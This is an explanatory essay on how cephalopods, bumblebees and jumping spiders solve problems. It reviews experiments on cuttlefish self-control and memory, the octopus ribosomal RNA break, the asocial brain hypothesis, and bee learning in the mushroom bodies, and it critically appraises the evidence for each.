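Editing also seems to have a drawback, because it limits how much the surrounding DNA can change. The enzymes recognise the sequences around an editing site, so a mutation there may stop the editing. These sequences make up more than a quarter of the protein-coding DNA and have changed unusually slowly. Natural selection would be unlikely to preserve so much DNA for editing if editing gave no advantage.

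But editing could be an advantage without making an animal more intelligent. It might, for example, help neurons keep working when the water gets colder. The contrast between clever cephalopods, which edit heavily, and *Nautilus*, which doesn't, is also weaker evidence than it seems. Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish probably inherited heavy editing from one ancestor, so they count as a single case. Their lineage also differs from that of *Nautilus* in many other ways, including the loss of the outer shell.

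The more recent discovery concerns the ribosome, which is made partly of RNA. Cottier's *A unique cellular trick may explain octopus intelligence* (2026) describes how Richard Han, then a graduate student at Harvard, noticed a break in a stretch of an octopus's ribosomal RNA. That stretch is identical in every other animal researchers have studied. The team published the finding in *Current Biology* in July 2026.

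To find out what the break does, the researchers engineered it into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The altered bacteria made fewer mistakes when building proteins. Faulty proteins can fold into the wrong shape and stick together in toxic clumps, so greater accuracy should reduce clumping. The team found fewer and smaller clumps in octopus tissue than in squid tissue, which lacks the break.

The bacterial experiment is good evidence that the break can make ribosomes more accurate, although a bacterium's ribosomes differ from an octopus's. The tissue comparison is weaker, because octopuses and squid differ in many other ways that could affect clumping.

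The link to intelligence is based on timing. The break seems to occur only in shallow-water octopuses, whose ancestors split from deep-water species about 100 million years ago and then evolved much larger nervous systems. Rishav Mitra, a lead author of the study, suggests that more accurate ribosomes could help neurons, which are long-lived and especially vulnerable to clumps. Nicholas Bellono, who worked on the study, told Cottier that the timing "maps perfectly" but that the team can't draw a direct connection between accuracy and intelligence. *Why Are Some Octopuses So Smart?* (Hashemi, 2026) has a bolder headline, which suggests that the mutation might be the answer.

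We can't tell from a single split between two groups which of the changes that followed it caused the others. The break might have allowed larger nervous systems to evolve, helped to protect them once they existed, or spread for reasons that had nothing to do with neurons. Most octopuses live only a year or two, which gives clumps less time to build up than they have in a human brain. Squid and cuttlefish have large brains and complex behaviour without the break, so it can't be necessary for either.

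Eli Eisenberg, a geneticist at Tel Aviv University who wasn't involved in the study, told Cottier that a proper test would mean altering the break in octopuses and looking for changes in learning, sensory processing or problem solving. Eisenberg expects this to be very difficult. An easier first step would be to compare clumps in the neurons of shallow-water and deep-water octopuses, which are much more closely related to each other than either is to squid.

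## Why solitary, short-lived animals evolved large brains

Most octopuses, squid and cuttlefish live for less than two years. They live alone or in anonymous schools, and many breed once and die. The main theories of how large brains evolved are based on long-lived animals that learn from parents and companions, so they don't obviously apply to cephalopods. Some cephalopod behavior resembles that of crows and apes, but few experiments have distinguished flexible thinking from simpler learning.

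### Waiting for a better meal

In 2021 the psychologist Alexandra Schnell and colleagues gave six common cuttlefish a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. Each cuttlefish faced two chambers, one with a piece of king prawn it could eat at once and the other with a live grass shrimp, which cuttlefish prefer. It could have the shrimp only after a delay, and only if it left the prawn alone. The delay began at 10 seconds and rose in steps of 10, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub standard snacks*. *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* reports that all six waited for the shrimp, and that the longest delay each would tolerate ranged from 50 to 130 seconds.

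The cuttlefish might just have learned to sit still during experiments. Keartes, in *Clever Cuttlefish Have Passed the Marshmallow Test*, describes a control in which they could see the shrimp but not get it. They took the prawn instead, so they waited only when waiting could get them the shrimp.

The university compares the longest waits with those of chimpanzees, but waiting times depend heavily on the procedure, as the very different results for grey parrots showed. *Inhibitory control in teleost fish*, a review of similar tests, also warns that these tasks need fairly complex training and are somewhat unnatural.

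The same cuttlefish then learned which of two markers, one dark grey and one white, led to food. Once the cuttlefish had learned this, the experimenters switched the reward to the other marker. The animals that had waited longest for shrimp were quicker to learn the first rule and to notice the switch. Schnell's team sees this as a link between self-control and intelligence. But only six cuttlefish took part, and two others refused, so the result could also reflect differences in health, hunger or nervousness that affected both tasks.

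The researchers suggest that cuttlefish evolved patience because they rely on camouflage. Cuttlefish spend long periods motionless on the seabed, hidden from predators, and come out only briefly to feed, so they may benefit from waiting for good prey. If that is right, self-control can evolve in animals that have no need to get along with companions.

### Remembering a particular meal

Episodic memory is memory of a particular event, as opposed to general knowledge. Animals can't describe their memories, so researchers test whether an animal can combine what happened, where and how long ago. They call this episodic-like memory, because the test can't show whether the animal experiences remembering. Scrub-jays passed such a test in 1998 and cuttlefish in 2013.

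In *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish* (2021), Schnell, Clayton and colleagues repeated the cuttlefish test with six animals aged about 10 months and six aged about 22 months, close to the end of their lives. The cuttlefish first learned that prawn meat became available again an hour after a meal, but live shrimp only after three hours. In the test, the researchers moved the two foods to new places every day. At a first meal, each cuttlefish saw where each food was, and one or three hours later it had to choose a place. Food appeared only after it had chosen correctly, so it couldn't see or smell the answer.

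Both age groups reached the pass mark of eight correct choices out of ten, and the older animals reached it sooner. Because the places changed daily, an animal that always returned to one spot would have failed. The evidence that they remembered *when* they had eaten is weaker, because a cuttlefish is probably hungrier after three hours than after one and could judge the delay by its hunger instead of remembering the meal.

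A separate experiment with 12 other cuttlefish gives some evidence that they can also track the time of day. They learned to visit one place for breakfast, another for lunch and a third for dinner. When the researchers skipped the earlier meals, 11 of the 12 still went to the right place for the time of day. If they had been counting meals, they would have gone to the breakfast spot.

People's episodic memory declines with age, but the old cuttlefish showed no decline, even though they died on average 26 days after the tests. Schnell and Clayton's team suggests that natural selection preserved their memory because cuttlefish compete for mates at the end of their lives. Nobody has tested whether they use this kind of memory in mating. The study also compared six old cuttlefish with six younger ones, so it could easily have missed a moderate decline.

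### Octopuses that watch and octopuses that carry shells

In 1992 the biologists Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto reported that octopuses can learn by watching each other. They trained common octopuses to choose one of two objects that differed only in colour. Untrained octopuses watched them choose and were then tested alone. The observers consistently picked the same object, and learned to do so faster than the trained animals had.

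The result surprised many people because wild octopuses have little obvious use for learning from each other, and it is still disputed. Seeing another octopus attack an object may simply draw the watcher's attention to that object, so that the watcher picks it without having learned anything about what the other octopus was doing. Octopuses are also colour-blind, so they must have told the objects apart by brightness, and an existing preference for light or dark objects could have affected their choices. Even so, *Giant genome of the vampire squid*, a 2025 genetics paper, lists learning by observation among the things cephalopods are known for.

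Observations in the wild have similar problems. Veined octopuses carry coconut shells across the open seabed and assemble them into a shelter when they need one. This looks like planning, because the shells are awkward to carry and bring no immediate benefit. Amodio (2019), in *Octopus intelligence*, points out that an octopus may carry shells only because it associates them with escaping a predator or with the calming effect of being covered. No one has tested which explanation is right. Amodio recommends suspending judgement on whether octopuses plan or reason about causes, and notes that researchers still argue about whether apes and corvids do.

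### The social brain hypothesis

The social brain hypothesis, first developed for primates, is that large brains evolved mainly because of the demands of group life. Alison Jolly and Nicholas Humphrey proposed early versions in the 1960s and 70s, and Robin Dunbar named it in the 1990s. An animal in a stable group has to cooperate, compete and sometimes deceive, and it benefits from knowing how the others get on with each other. The number of relationships grows much faster than the group. Five animals form 10 possible pairs, and 50 form 1,225.

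*Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that some measure of social life goes with larger brains in several groups of animals. In primates, brain size increases with group size. Among whales and dolphins, species with medium-sized groups have the largest brains. Birds that live in groups of 5 to 30 seem to have larger brains for their size than solitary birds or those in huge flocks, which suggests that the quality of relationships matters more than the number of companions. A recent meta-analysis found that more social animals tend to do better on measures of cognition, though most of the studies it covered were on mammals and birds.

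The best recent support comes from fish. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (Ma, Bose and colleagues, 2025) compared two wild populations of a small cichlid that shelters in empty snail shells in Lake Tanganyika. In one population, the shells lie close together and a fish has about six neighbours within half a metre. In the other, the shells are usually more than ten metres apart and a fish has at most its breeding partner nearby. The crowded fish interacted nearly seven times as often but fed at about the same rate. At average body weight, their brains were about 17% larger.

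Studying one species removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between species. But the 43 brains Ma and colleagues measured came from only two populations, so any other difference between the two sites could explain the difference in brain size. For instance, a dense shell bed is a more complicated place to live than open sand. Fish brains also change with experience, so the crowded fish may have grown larger brains during their lives rather than evolved them.

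Other vertebrates fit the hypothesis badly. A large study of primates found that eating fruit predicted brain size better than group size did. Fruit supplies plenty of energy, and finding it takes a good memory for places. In carnivores, an apparent link between social life and brain growth held only in the dog family once researchers included fossils. Among both African mole-rats and reptiles, solitary species have larger brains than social ones.

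Behavioural tests give similarly mixed results. In one study, 567 animals from 36 species had to resist reaching straight for food behind a transparent barrier or searching where food had been before. Species with larger brains did better, but group size did not strongly predict performance. *The comparative science of “self-control”* questions whether these tests show how self-control evolved, so the study is better evidence about restraining a habitual movement than about choosing to wait.

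### Why cephalopods are a hard case

*Grow Smart and Die Young* (Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019) compares cephalopods with three groups of clever vertebrates. The cephalopod column in its table leaves out *Nautilus*, which has kept its outer shell.

| | Cephalopods | Corvids | Whales and dolphins | Apes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifespan | 6 months to 2 years | Over 15 years | Over 40 years | Over 40 years |
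| Parental care | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long-term bonds | None | With a mate | With several others | With several others |
| Danger from predators | High | Limited | Limited | Limited |

Some octopuses guard their eggs, but generations rarely overlap, so the young can't learn from their parents. Squid that swim in schools don't seem to form lasting relationships. Cannibalism also makes it risky to live near others. Basava and colleagues found records of it in 21 of the 79 species they studied, and for most of the others there was no data either way.

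Not all octopuses are solitary. Mated pairs of the larger Pacific striped octopus share dens and food, and some other octopuses live close together and interact often. Mating can also be complicated. A male mourning cuttlefish sometimes courts a female with one side of its body while displaying female colours to a rival male on the other. Researchers have seen males do this only when one female and one rival were present, perhaps because more onlookers would see through the disguise. Amodio and colleagues think such contests may have added to the pressure for intelligence, since a mating attempt can end with one partner eating the other.

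Counting brief encounters like these as social life would make the social brain hypothesis fit cephalopods, but it would also make the hypothesis hard to refute, because nearly every animal has to find a mate. The usual version, which is about stable groups and lasting bonds, doesn't explain large brains in cephalopods, though it may still explain them in primates. The psychologist Jennifer Vonk told Keartes that we can't know whether group life matters for complex cognition unless less social species turn out to lack that kind of cognition. Cephalopods are good evidence that large brains can evolve without group life.

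### Did losing the shell make cephalopods clever?

Amodio and colleagues propose that cephalopods became intelligent and short-lived for the same reason. They suggest that about 530 million years ago, the ancestors of cephalopods began to use their shells to float. A more centralised brain may have helped them control their arms and swim. About 275 million years ago, the shell became internal in the ancestors of squid and cuttlefish and disappeared in the ancestors of octopuses.

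Without the shell, the animals could squeeze into crevices and move into many new habitats, where finding food posed harder problems. They were also much more vulnerable to predators. Modern cephalopods are hunted by fish, seabirds, dolphins and each other, and these predators don't all use the same senses, so a fixed response would fail against some of them. Young cuttlefish, for example, flash false eyespots at predators that hunt by sight, but flee at once from those that hunt by smell.

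High mortality also favours breeding early. If animals have a 20% chance of surviving each year, only 4% will reach the age of two and about 1 in 3,000 will reach five, so natural selection will do little to preserve bodies that could last longer. If the chance is 90%, then 59% will reach five, and it makes sense to grow slowly and breed several times.

Large brains apparently evolved differently in apes, whales and crows. These animals escape many predators by being large, flying, climbing or living in groups, which allowed them to evolve long lives and long childhoods. Predators may even have contributed to the social brain in primates, by driving them into larger groups whose members had to deal with each other.

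Comparisons among cephalopods support the proposal's claim about lifespan. *Nautilus* lives for up to 20 years and breeds repeatedly. Vampire squid, which live in deep water where predators are scarcer, also breed more than once, and one deep-sea octopus guarded its eggs for more than 50 months. But cold water slows growth and development, so the scarcity of predators can't fully explain long lives in the deep sea.

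The part about intelligence has weaker support. Several groups of sea slugs independently lost their shells and evolved short lives, but they defended themselves with poisons and camouflage and never evolved large brains, so losing a shell clearly isn't enough. Amodio and colleagues reply that cephalopods already had fairly complex brains when they lost their shells, so a little more brain was useful to them but not to a slug. This is plausible, but they proposed it to explain a case that would otherwise count against their explanation.

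Mollo, Amodeo and Ghiselin (2019), in *Can Intelligence Gradually Evolve in a Shell?*, objected that cephalopods must have become intelligent before they lost their shells, because soft animals with neither a shell nor the intelligence to avoid predators would have died out. Schnell, Ostojic and Fiorito replied in *Shell Loss in Cephalopods* that their account never required intelligence to appear suddenly, and that a mollusc does not need another defence before it can lose its shell.

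A gradual version avoids much of the difficulty. A slightly smaller shell would make an animal faster but more exposed, which would favour slightly better ways of avoiding predators. Those would then let the animal survive with a still smaller shell. In that case it makes little sense to ask whether intelligence or shell loss came first.

Fossils provide a little evidence on this question. *Anatomy and evolution of the first Coleoidea in the Carboniferous* describes early cephalopods with internal shells from a period that ended about 299 million years ago, earlier than the date Amodio and colleagues give. According to the paper, ink, flexible camouflage and poison all evolved later, so these animals seem to have survived without them. They may have done so by swimming better, because an internal shell allows fins near the rear of the body, which would help them swim horizontally. This counts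 against the claim that chemical or visual defences had to come first, though the animals could still have been clever.

The fossils are also consistent with the brain growing long after the shell changed. *Molecular clocks indicate turnover and diversification of modern coleoid cephalopods* places the spread of the modern groups in the Mesozoic, the age of the dinosaurs, when these cephalopods came to hunt much as fish do. Competition with fish might therefore have mattered more than the original loss of protection. *‘Arm brains’ (axial nerves) of Jurassic coleoids* concludes from preserved nerve cords that the nervous system was already advanced in early members of the group, but by its own account has no satisfying answer about what drove cephalopod intelligence.

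### A model in which animals learn alone

Amodio and colleagues made their case in words. Basava and colleagues started from a mathematical model that Michael Muthukrishna, one of the team, had published with others in 2018. It belongs to the cultural brain hypothesis, which holds that brains evolved to acquire, store and manage useful information, whether an animal learns it from others or works it out alone. The model makes three assumptions:

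1. Larger brains are costly. They use more energy and take longer to develop, so an animal does best with the smallest brain it can manage with.
2. Larger brains can hold more useful knowledge, such as how to find food or avoid predators.
3. An animal with more useful knowledge has more offspring or is less likely to die before it breeds.

A toy calculation, much simpler than the published model, shows why a rich habitat should then favour a large brain. Let *b* be brain size and *r* the amount of food that knowledge brings in. Suppose each addition to the brain helps less than the one before:

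net benefit = *r* × √*b* − *b*

The best brain size is (*r* / 2)², where *r* is how rewarding knowledge is. Making knowledge 50% more rewarding, by raising *r* from 4 to 6, more than doubles the best brain size, from 4 units to 9.

In computer simulations of the full model, animals came to rely mostly on learning from others only under a fairly narrow range of conditions, which included being able to copy accurately. Under most conditions they learned mainly by trial and error, and some of these solitary learners still evolved large brains if their habitat was rich enough. Basava and colleagues call the idea that large brains can evolve this way the asocial brain hypothesis.

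The model makes different predictions about social life and childhood for animals that learn alone. A solitary learner gains little from having more companions, so brain size should have no relationship with group living, or even a negative one. Learning alone is also slow, and there is no store of group knowledge to make a long childhood worthwhile, so the animal should start using what it knows early. The model wasn't designed for cephalopods and leaves out some features of their lives, including how they reproduce.

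### Brains and habitats in 79 species

To test these predictions, Basava and colleagues went through 3,933 papers and collected data on 115 variables for all 79 species with comparable measurements of adult brains. They registered their predictions in advance. Only habitat, depth and sociality had complete enough data for the main results.

The statistical model predicts total brain volume, including the optic lobes, from body size and one or more other features. Body size here means the length of the mantle, the sack-like part of the body that holds the organs. The model also accounts for the tendency of related species to be alike and for researchers having studied some species much more than others.

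The effects are in standard deviations of the logarithm of brain volume, a measure of how much species typically vary. A species living on or near the seafloor is predicted to have a brain 0.58 standard deviations larger than an open-water species of the same length. For depth and other quantities, the effect is the predicted change in brain size when the quantity increases by one standard deviation. For body size, this effect is about 0.75.

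| Feature | Effect on brain size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lives on or near the seafloor | 0.58 | 0.08 to 1.07 |
| Minimum depth | −0.17 | −0.28 to −0.04 |
| Maximum depth | −0.10 | −0.26 to 0.04 |
| Lives in groups | −0.26 | −0.60 to 0.17 |
| Kinds of predator | 0.08 | −0.11 to 0.27 |
| Kinds of prey | 0.02 | −0.20 to 0.25 |
| Number of defensive behaviours | −0.04 | −0.25 to 0.23 |
| Number of foraging behaviours | −0.06 | −0.30 to 0.18 |

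The first two rows fit the prediction that rich habitats favour large brains, because shallow water and the seafloor generally offer more food and more kinds of prey than deep or open water. But the size of the habitat effect is very uncertain. When the team separated species that live strictly on the bottom from those that also swim above it, the estimate for the first group was 0.54, with an interval that just included zero.

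The interval for group living includes zero too, so the effect could be negative, zero or slightly positive, but it is unlikely to be strongly positive. The estimate was almost the same, at −0.24, among the 54 species of squid, cuttlefish and their close relatives, so solitary octopuses with large brains can't fully explain the negative estimate. However, 11 species that tolerate company without forming schools had somewhat larger brains than solitary ones, by 0.37, again with an interval that just included zero.

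This is a weak test of the social brain hypothesis as it applies to vertebrates, because "lives in groups" here mostly means swimming in a school, and hardly any cephalopods have the lasting relationships that are supposed to require a large brain. It is also a fairly weak test of the asocial model, which allows a weak, absent or negative effect of group living, so only a clearly positive effect would have counted against it. The model's prediction about rich habitats could more easily have been wrong, but most ecological theories make the same prediction.

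One of the model's predictions, that animals with larger brains should have a wider range of behaviour, failed. The number of known defensive and foraging behaviours had no clear relationship with brain size. The team attributes this to gaps in the data, which is reasonable, because fewer behaviours will be known for species that few people have watched. The results on childhood were inconsistent, since brain size increased with the latest recorded age of maturity but not with the earliest.

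### Why the result isn't causal

Muthukrishna said in a London School of Economics news item that cephalopods reveal "another path to bigger brains" (Cockerill, 2026, *Octopus Brains Defy a Long-Held Rule About Why Animals Evolve Intelligence*). The paper's title likewise says that ecological factors "explain" brain size, but its text states that the findings are not causal.

Basava and colleagues give three possible explanations for the correlation between habitat and brain size. Rich, complex habitats may favour larger brains, as the model assumes. Species that already had large brains may have been better able to move into such habitats. Or the habitat may favour some other trait that tends to evolve along with a large brain. Living on the seafloor, for example, might favour skilful arms, which might need more neurons to control them. Comparing living species can't distinguish between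 these explanations because it doesn't show which change came first.

Predators are another possible cause. The seafloor may have more kinds of predator as well as more food, and Amodio's account predicts larger brains there because of the predators. The estimated effect of predators was slightly positive overall and larger among seafloor species, at 0.24, but both intervals included zero. Predators were measured by how many broad categories of animal, such as bony fish or birds, eat a species, not by how often its members get eaten. A cephalopod with one very common predator may be in more danger than one with five rare ones. Comparing places that have plenty of food but few predators with places that have little food but many predators would help to separate the two accounts.

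The measurements could also produce part of the pattern. Mantle length leaves out the arms, which make up much of an octopus's body, so a bottom-dwelling octopus may seem to have a large brain for its size partly because the measure underestimates its size. Allowing for family relationships should reduce this problem but may not remove it. Comparing species across depths raises a similar problem, because the brain volumes include the optic lobes. Species in dark water may need less tissue for vision, in which case a smaller brain would be weak evidence of their ability to solve problems. Ponte and colleagues found that cephalopods with similar ways of life often devote similar shares of the brain to particular functions, though they could check the influence of ancestry in fewer than 30 species.

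Researchers have measured brains in only about a tenth of the roughly 820 living cephalopod species, and most of those species are represented by a single animal. Where values for some features were missing, including nearly a third of those for diet, the statistical model estimated them from the other features. This uses the available data well, but it can't recover patterns that nobody has observed. Data on learning are even scarcer. Basava and colleagues found records of abilities such as long-term memory for only seven or eight species, too few to show whether the cephalopods with the largest brains are also the best at solving problems.

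## What bees and jumping spiders do with very small brains

A bumblebee has about a million neurons, according to Scientific American's *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems* (2026), roughly 1/500 as many as an octopus. It also has little time to learn, since bumblebees forage for only about eight days on average. Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia*, which hunt other spiders, are about a centimetre long. If animals like these can solve new problems, then doing so doesn't require a large brain. But bees learn to link colours and smells with food so quickly that they may complete a laboratory puzzle by simple learning alone.

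### Pulling a string to reach a flower

In *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling* (2016), Alem, Perry and colleagues taught bumblebees that blue artificial flowers held sugar water, then put the flowers under a small transparent table. Each flower had a string that stuck out past the table's edge. A bee could see the flower but had to pull it out by the string to drink.

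| Experience before the test | Bees that got the flower |
|---|---|
| None, first attempt | 0 of 291 |
| None, second attempt | 2 of 25 |
| Training in small steps | 23 of 40 |
| Watching a trained bee ten times | 15 of 25 |
| Watching flowers move with no bee pulling | 0 of 15 |
| Watching a trained bee, then facing a coiled string | 0 of 27 |

Successfully training a bee took about five hours, with the flower placed a little further under the table at each step. The two bees that succeeded without help explored unusually widely and first moved the string by accident.

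The coiled string tests whether a bee understands what pulling does. Every tug on a straight string brings the flower closer, which encourages the bee to keep pulling, but the first tugs on a coiled string only take up slack. Long-tailed macaques and wolves have solved this version, but none of the 27 bees did. Three of eight bees with long practice managed it, so a strong habit can sometimes keep a bee pulling even when the flower doesn't move at first.

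The bees that watched seem to have learned where to go but not how to pull the string. When the string was where they had seen it, 92% flew straight to that side of the table. But successful observers took about three minutes to get the flower, compared with 22 seconds for experienced bees, so they apparently worked out the pulling by trial and error.

String pulling can spread through a bee colony from one trained bee. Alem and colleagues put a trained bee in each of three colonies and let the foragers visit the table in pairs. After 150 visits per colony, 54 of the 104 foragers could pull strings. In three colonies without a trained bee, none learned. In one colony, the skill kept spreading after the original demonstrator died.

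In *Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings … indicate means-end comprehension?* (2024), Wen, Lu and colleagues tested whether bees understand that a string must be connected to the flower. They offered each bee two flowers, one attached to a string and one separated from its string by a gap. Only 10 of 21 bees without string experience pulled the attached string first, about what guessing would produce. Among bees trained to pull strings, 17 of 18 pulled the attached string first when the broken string pointed at its flower, and 13 of 18 when it lay off to one side.

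Trained bees could have succeeded by remembering what a string attached to a flower looks like. Wen and colleagues tested this by hiding that lollipop-like shape from ten bees throughout their training, and only five of them chose the attached string first. Another 20 bees had normal training but faced a coiled string in the test, and 11 chose correctly. The researchers concluded that bees match what they see to a remembered image.

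The coiled string is better evidence for this than the test that hid the connection during training. Hiding the connection also removes the information a bee would need to understand it, so the result would be the same under either explanation. But failing doesn't set bees apart from clever birds, since New Caledonian crows also showed no preference for the connected string when they couldn't see the food getting closer.

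### A box that takes two steps

Pulling a string brings the reward nearer at once. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) built a box that gave no reward for the first step. A bee had to push aside a blue tab that blocked a red one, then push the red tab to turn the lid and uncover the sugar water.

No bee opened the two-step box without help, although two colonies had access to it for 36 hours and a third for 72. In Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues (2023), *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*, 13 bees in two colonies had learned without a demonstrator to open a simpler box that needed only one push. Even the demonstrators for the two-step box wouldn't touch the blue tab until the experimenters put a temporary reward under it, and their training took about two days.

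Fifteen untrained bees then each spent 30 to 40 sessions with a demonstrator. Five of them passed a test of opening the box alone, though they had never received a reward for pushing the blue tab. Only two went on to open ten or more boxes by themselves. Bridges and colleagues argue that these bees learned from others something they couldn't have discovered alone, an ability that many researchers had considered unique to humans.

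They also offer a simpler account of how the bees learned the sequence. Some demonstrators pushed the blue tab, moved away and came back to push the red one. Others squeezed between the tabs in one continuous movement, which brought the first step closer in time to the reward. An observer following close behind would make nearly the same movement and then drink, so it could learn the sequence without intending to copy the demonstrator.

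Five of the ten observers whose demonstrators squeezed succeeded, but none of the five whose demonstrators used two separate pushes did. This fits the simpler account, but the numbers are small. If the technique made no difference, there would still be about an 8% chance that all five successful learners had squeezing demonstrators.

The comparison with human culture is also incomplete, because people invented the solution and used extra rewards to teach it to the first bees. The experiment shows that a bee can pick up a behaviour that bees are very unlikely to discover, but not that bees build on one another's inventions.

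### Using a ball as a step

*Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior* (Loukola, Perry and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which bumblebees first learned that a ball in a particular place meant food. The researchers then moved the ball away, and the bees had to bring it back. Bees that watched a live or model bee do this learned more efficiently than bees that saw a hidden magnet move the ball or saw no demonstration. Only a few bees found the solution on their own, according to Science News (*Score! Bumblebees see how to sink ball in goal*, 2017).

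The demonstrators had moved the ball furthest from the goal, but most of the successful observers used the nearest one, even when it was a different colour. This looks like an improvement based on understanding the aim of the task, but it could also happen because a bee flying to where it expects food meets the nearest ball first and treats it as similar to the one it saw. The movement isn't entirely new to bees either. The bumblebee researcher Dave Goulson told Science News that they drag nesting material backwards in much the same way.

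A more recent experiment is harder to explain this way. *Spontaneous problem-solving in bumble bees* (Bhambore, Akmeşe and colleagues, 2026) adapted a century-old test in which chimpanzees stacked boxes to reach a banana. The researchers put a bee in a chamber too low for it to fly but too high for it to reach the ceiling from the floor. A blue flower was on the ceiling, above one of several pits. The bee had 15 minutes to roll a foam ball into that pit and climb on top of the ball.

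About three-quarters of the fully trained bees succeeded. Scientific American reports that 16 of 22 did, but Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Can Solve Problems on the Fly* (2026) gives that figure for a version in which a barrier hid the flower. Michigan Public's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* (2026) reports a success rate of about 80% with barriers.

How surprising this is depends on what the bees already knew. The University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science* (2026) quotes Bhambore saying that they "had never been trained to roll the ball". But Prisco's *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment* (2026) describes how they had learned to push a ball off a flower to reach the sugar underneath. Bees that had learned only about the flower, or about neither the flower nor the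 ball, all failed.

The evolutionary psychologist Nichola Raihani argues in *Can bees stop doing stuff, please?* (2026) that the bees succeeded because they had learned to associate moving the ball with getting food. Olli Loukola, a senior member of the team, says instead that bees need to encounter the ball beforehand to get over their fear of it. According to Prisco, neither of the groups that failed had seen the ball before, so their failure fits both explanations. The experiment needed another group that knew the ball was harmless but had never obtained food by moving it.

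An association alone wouldn't fully explain what the bees did, because in training they pushed the ball away from the flower and in the test they had to bring it closer. They might have done so by accident, since bumblebees roll balls even without a reward. To test this, the team built an arena with two compartments and put the flower in one of them. The bees had seen earlier where the flower was, but they couldn't see it from the ball's starting position. Random rolling should have taken the ball to each compartment about equally often, but Raihani reports that the bees overwhelmingly chose the one with the flower.

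This is good evidence that a bee can remember a hidden place and move an object towards it. It is less clear whether the bee knows that the ball will work as a step. It might bring a ball it associates with food to a place where it expects food, then climb on it while searching. Bhambore told Scientific American that the next test is to offer bees a choice between objects that would work and objects that wouldn't. A bee that understood the problem should choose correctly before trying either.

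Differences between individual bees suggest that exploration matters too. McWaters, Kearsley and colleagues (2026), in *Bumble bees that follow a stricter routine innovate less*, gave bumblebees artificial flowers of unfamiliar shapes, including one with a cap that they had to remove. Bees that foraged faster, and those that didn't stick to a fixed route between flowers, got to the sugar water sooner. The two bees that discovered string pulling were similarly adventurous. But McWaters and colleagues point out that bees evolved to get nectar out of complicated flowers, so an unfamiliar flower may not be an entirely new kind of problem.

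### How the mushroom bodies learn

Biologists understand insect learning best in the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures that contain about a third of a honeybee's neurons. Most of the details come from fruit flies, whose mushroom bodies are much smaller but have a similar layout.

In a fruit fly, smell signals arrive through about 50 types of input. Each mushroom body spreads them over some 2,000 small neurons called Kenyon cells. Each Kenyon cell receives a largely random mixture of around six or seven inputs and fires only when several are active at once. A large inhibitory neuron also dampens activity in all the Kenyon cells. As a result, any one smell activates only about 5 to 10% of them.

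The Kenyon cells send their signals to a much smaller number of output neurons. Some of these encourage the fly to approach a smell, and others encourage it to stay away. If the fly tastes sugar while it smells something, other neurons release dopamine onto the connections between the Kenyon cells and the outputs. The dopamine weakens the connections from the active Kenyon cells to outputs that favour avoidance, so the fly approaches the next time it meets that smell. Punishment instead weakens connections to outputs that favour approach. Connections from inactive Kenyon cells change little, which protects what the fly has learned about other smells.

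A simplified example shows why it helps to have many cells with few active at once. Suppose an insect has 20 types of input. Smells A and B each activate 10 of them and have 8 in common, so at this stage the smells are 80% alike. Now give the insect one Kenyon cell for every possible set of four inputs, 4,845 cells in all, and let each cell fire only if all four of its inputs are active:

cells that respond to A = ways to choose 4 inputs from 10 = 210

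cells that respond to both A and B = ways to choose 4 inputs from the 8 in common = 70

B also activates 210 cells, so the overlap has dropped from 80% to 33%. Each smell now activates only about 4% of the cells.

Suppose the insect then gets sugar with smell A, and learning completely silences the connections from A's 210 cells to an output that promotes avoidance. Smell B still reaches that output through 140 of its own 210 cells, so it keeps two-thirds of its effect. If the insect had learned directly from the 20 inputs, B would have kept only 2 of its 10 connections, or a fifth of its effect, so the insect would have treated B much like A.

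Too much separation would be harmful, because two flowers of the same species never smell exactly alike. In the example, a smell that shares 9 of A's 10 inputs activates 126 of the same 210 cells, or 60%, so much of what the insect learned about A still applies. *Insect-Inspired Robots* (2021) describes this ability to respond to a distorted version of something familiar as an important characteristic of insects, and reports it for smell, sight and taste. Real Kenyon cells separate smells less neatly than those in the example, since they don't cover every combination of inputs and don't need all their inputs to be active. The small cells in the octopus's vertical lobe mostly have one main input each, so they can't separate patterns in this way.

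A bee's mushroom bodies also receive visual signals, so the same kind of circuit could plausibly store the image of a string attached to a flower. But moving a ball to a hidden place requires memory for location and control of movement, which depend partly on other regions of the insect brain. Researchers haven't yet observed a bumblebee's brain activity while it solves the ball problem, though Loukola told Michigan Public that this may one day be possible.

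### Spiders that choose a route in advance

The jumping spider *Portia* often approaches another spider in its web by a long detour and loses sight of it on the way. *Extended spider cognition* (2017), a review, credits Tarsitano and Jackson with demonstrating that *Portia* can plan such a route. In an experiment of this kind described in *Scene analysis in the natural environment*, the spider starts on a pedestal from which it can see prey in one of two trays. It can reach each tray only by climbing a bent metal rod that rises from the ground. The spider looks around, then climbs down to the ground, where it can't see the prey. It then heads for the rod that leads to the prey, even if that means walking in the opposite direction.

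Cross and Jackson tested the ability more widely in 2016. According to *Arthropod Intelligence?* (2020), a spider on top of a tower could see two raised paths, one leading to lures made from dead prey spiders and the other to dead leaves of a similar size. The tower and paths stood on a platform surrounded by shallow water. *Portia* avoids getting wet, so it had to climb down, walk away from the lures and find the start of the right path. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* reports that all 15 species of spider-eating jumping spider given such a test chose the correct path more often than expected by chance.

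The spiders couldn't see or smell the prey when they chose a path, so they must have remembered something from the tower, though not necessarily the whole route. As they climbed down, they seemed intent on the start of the correct path. Their plan may have been only to reach that spot, and the path would then have led them to the food.

In a comparable test, octopuses saw food behind a barrier, entered an opaque corridor and had to choose between two exits. *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* (2017) reports that they chose correctly in about three out of four trials. Tests like these are better evidence of short-term memory for a goal than of an ability to imagine a complete route.

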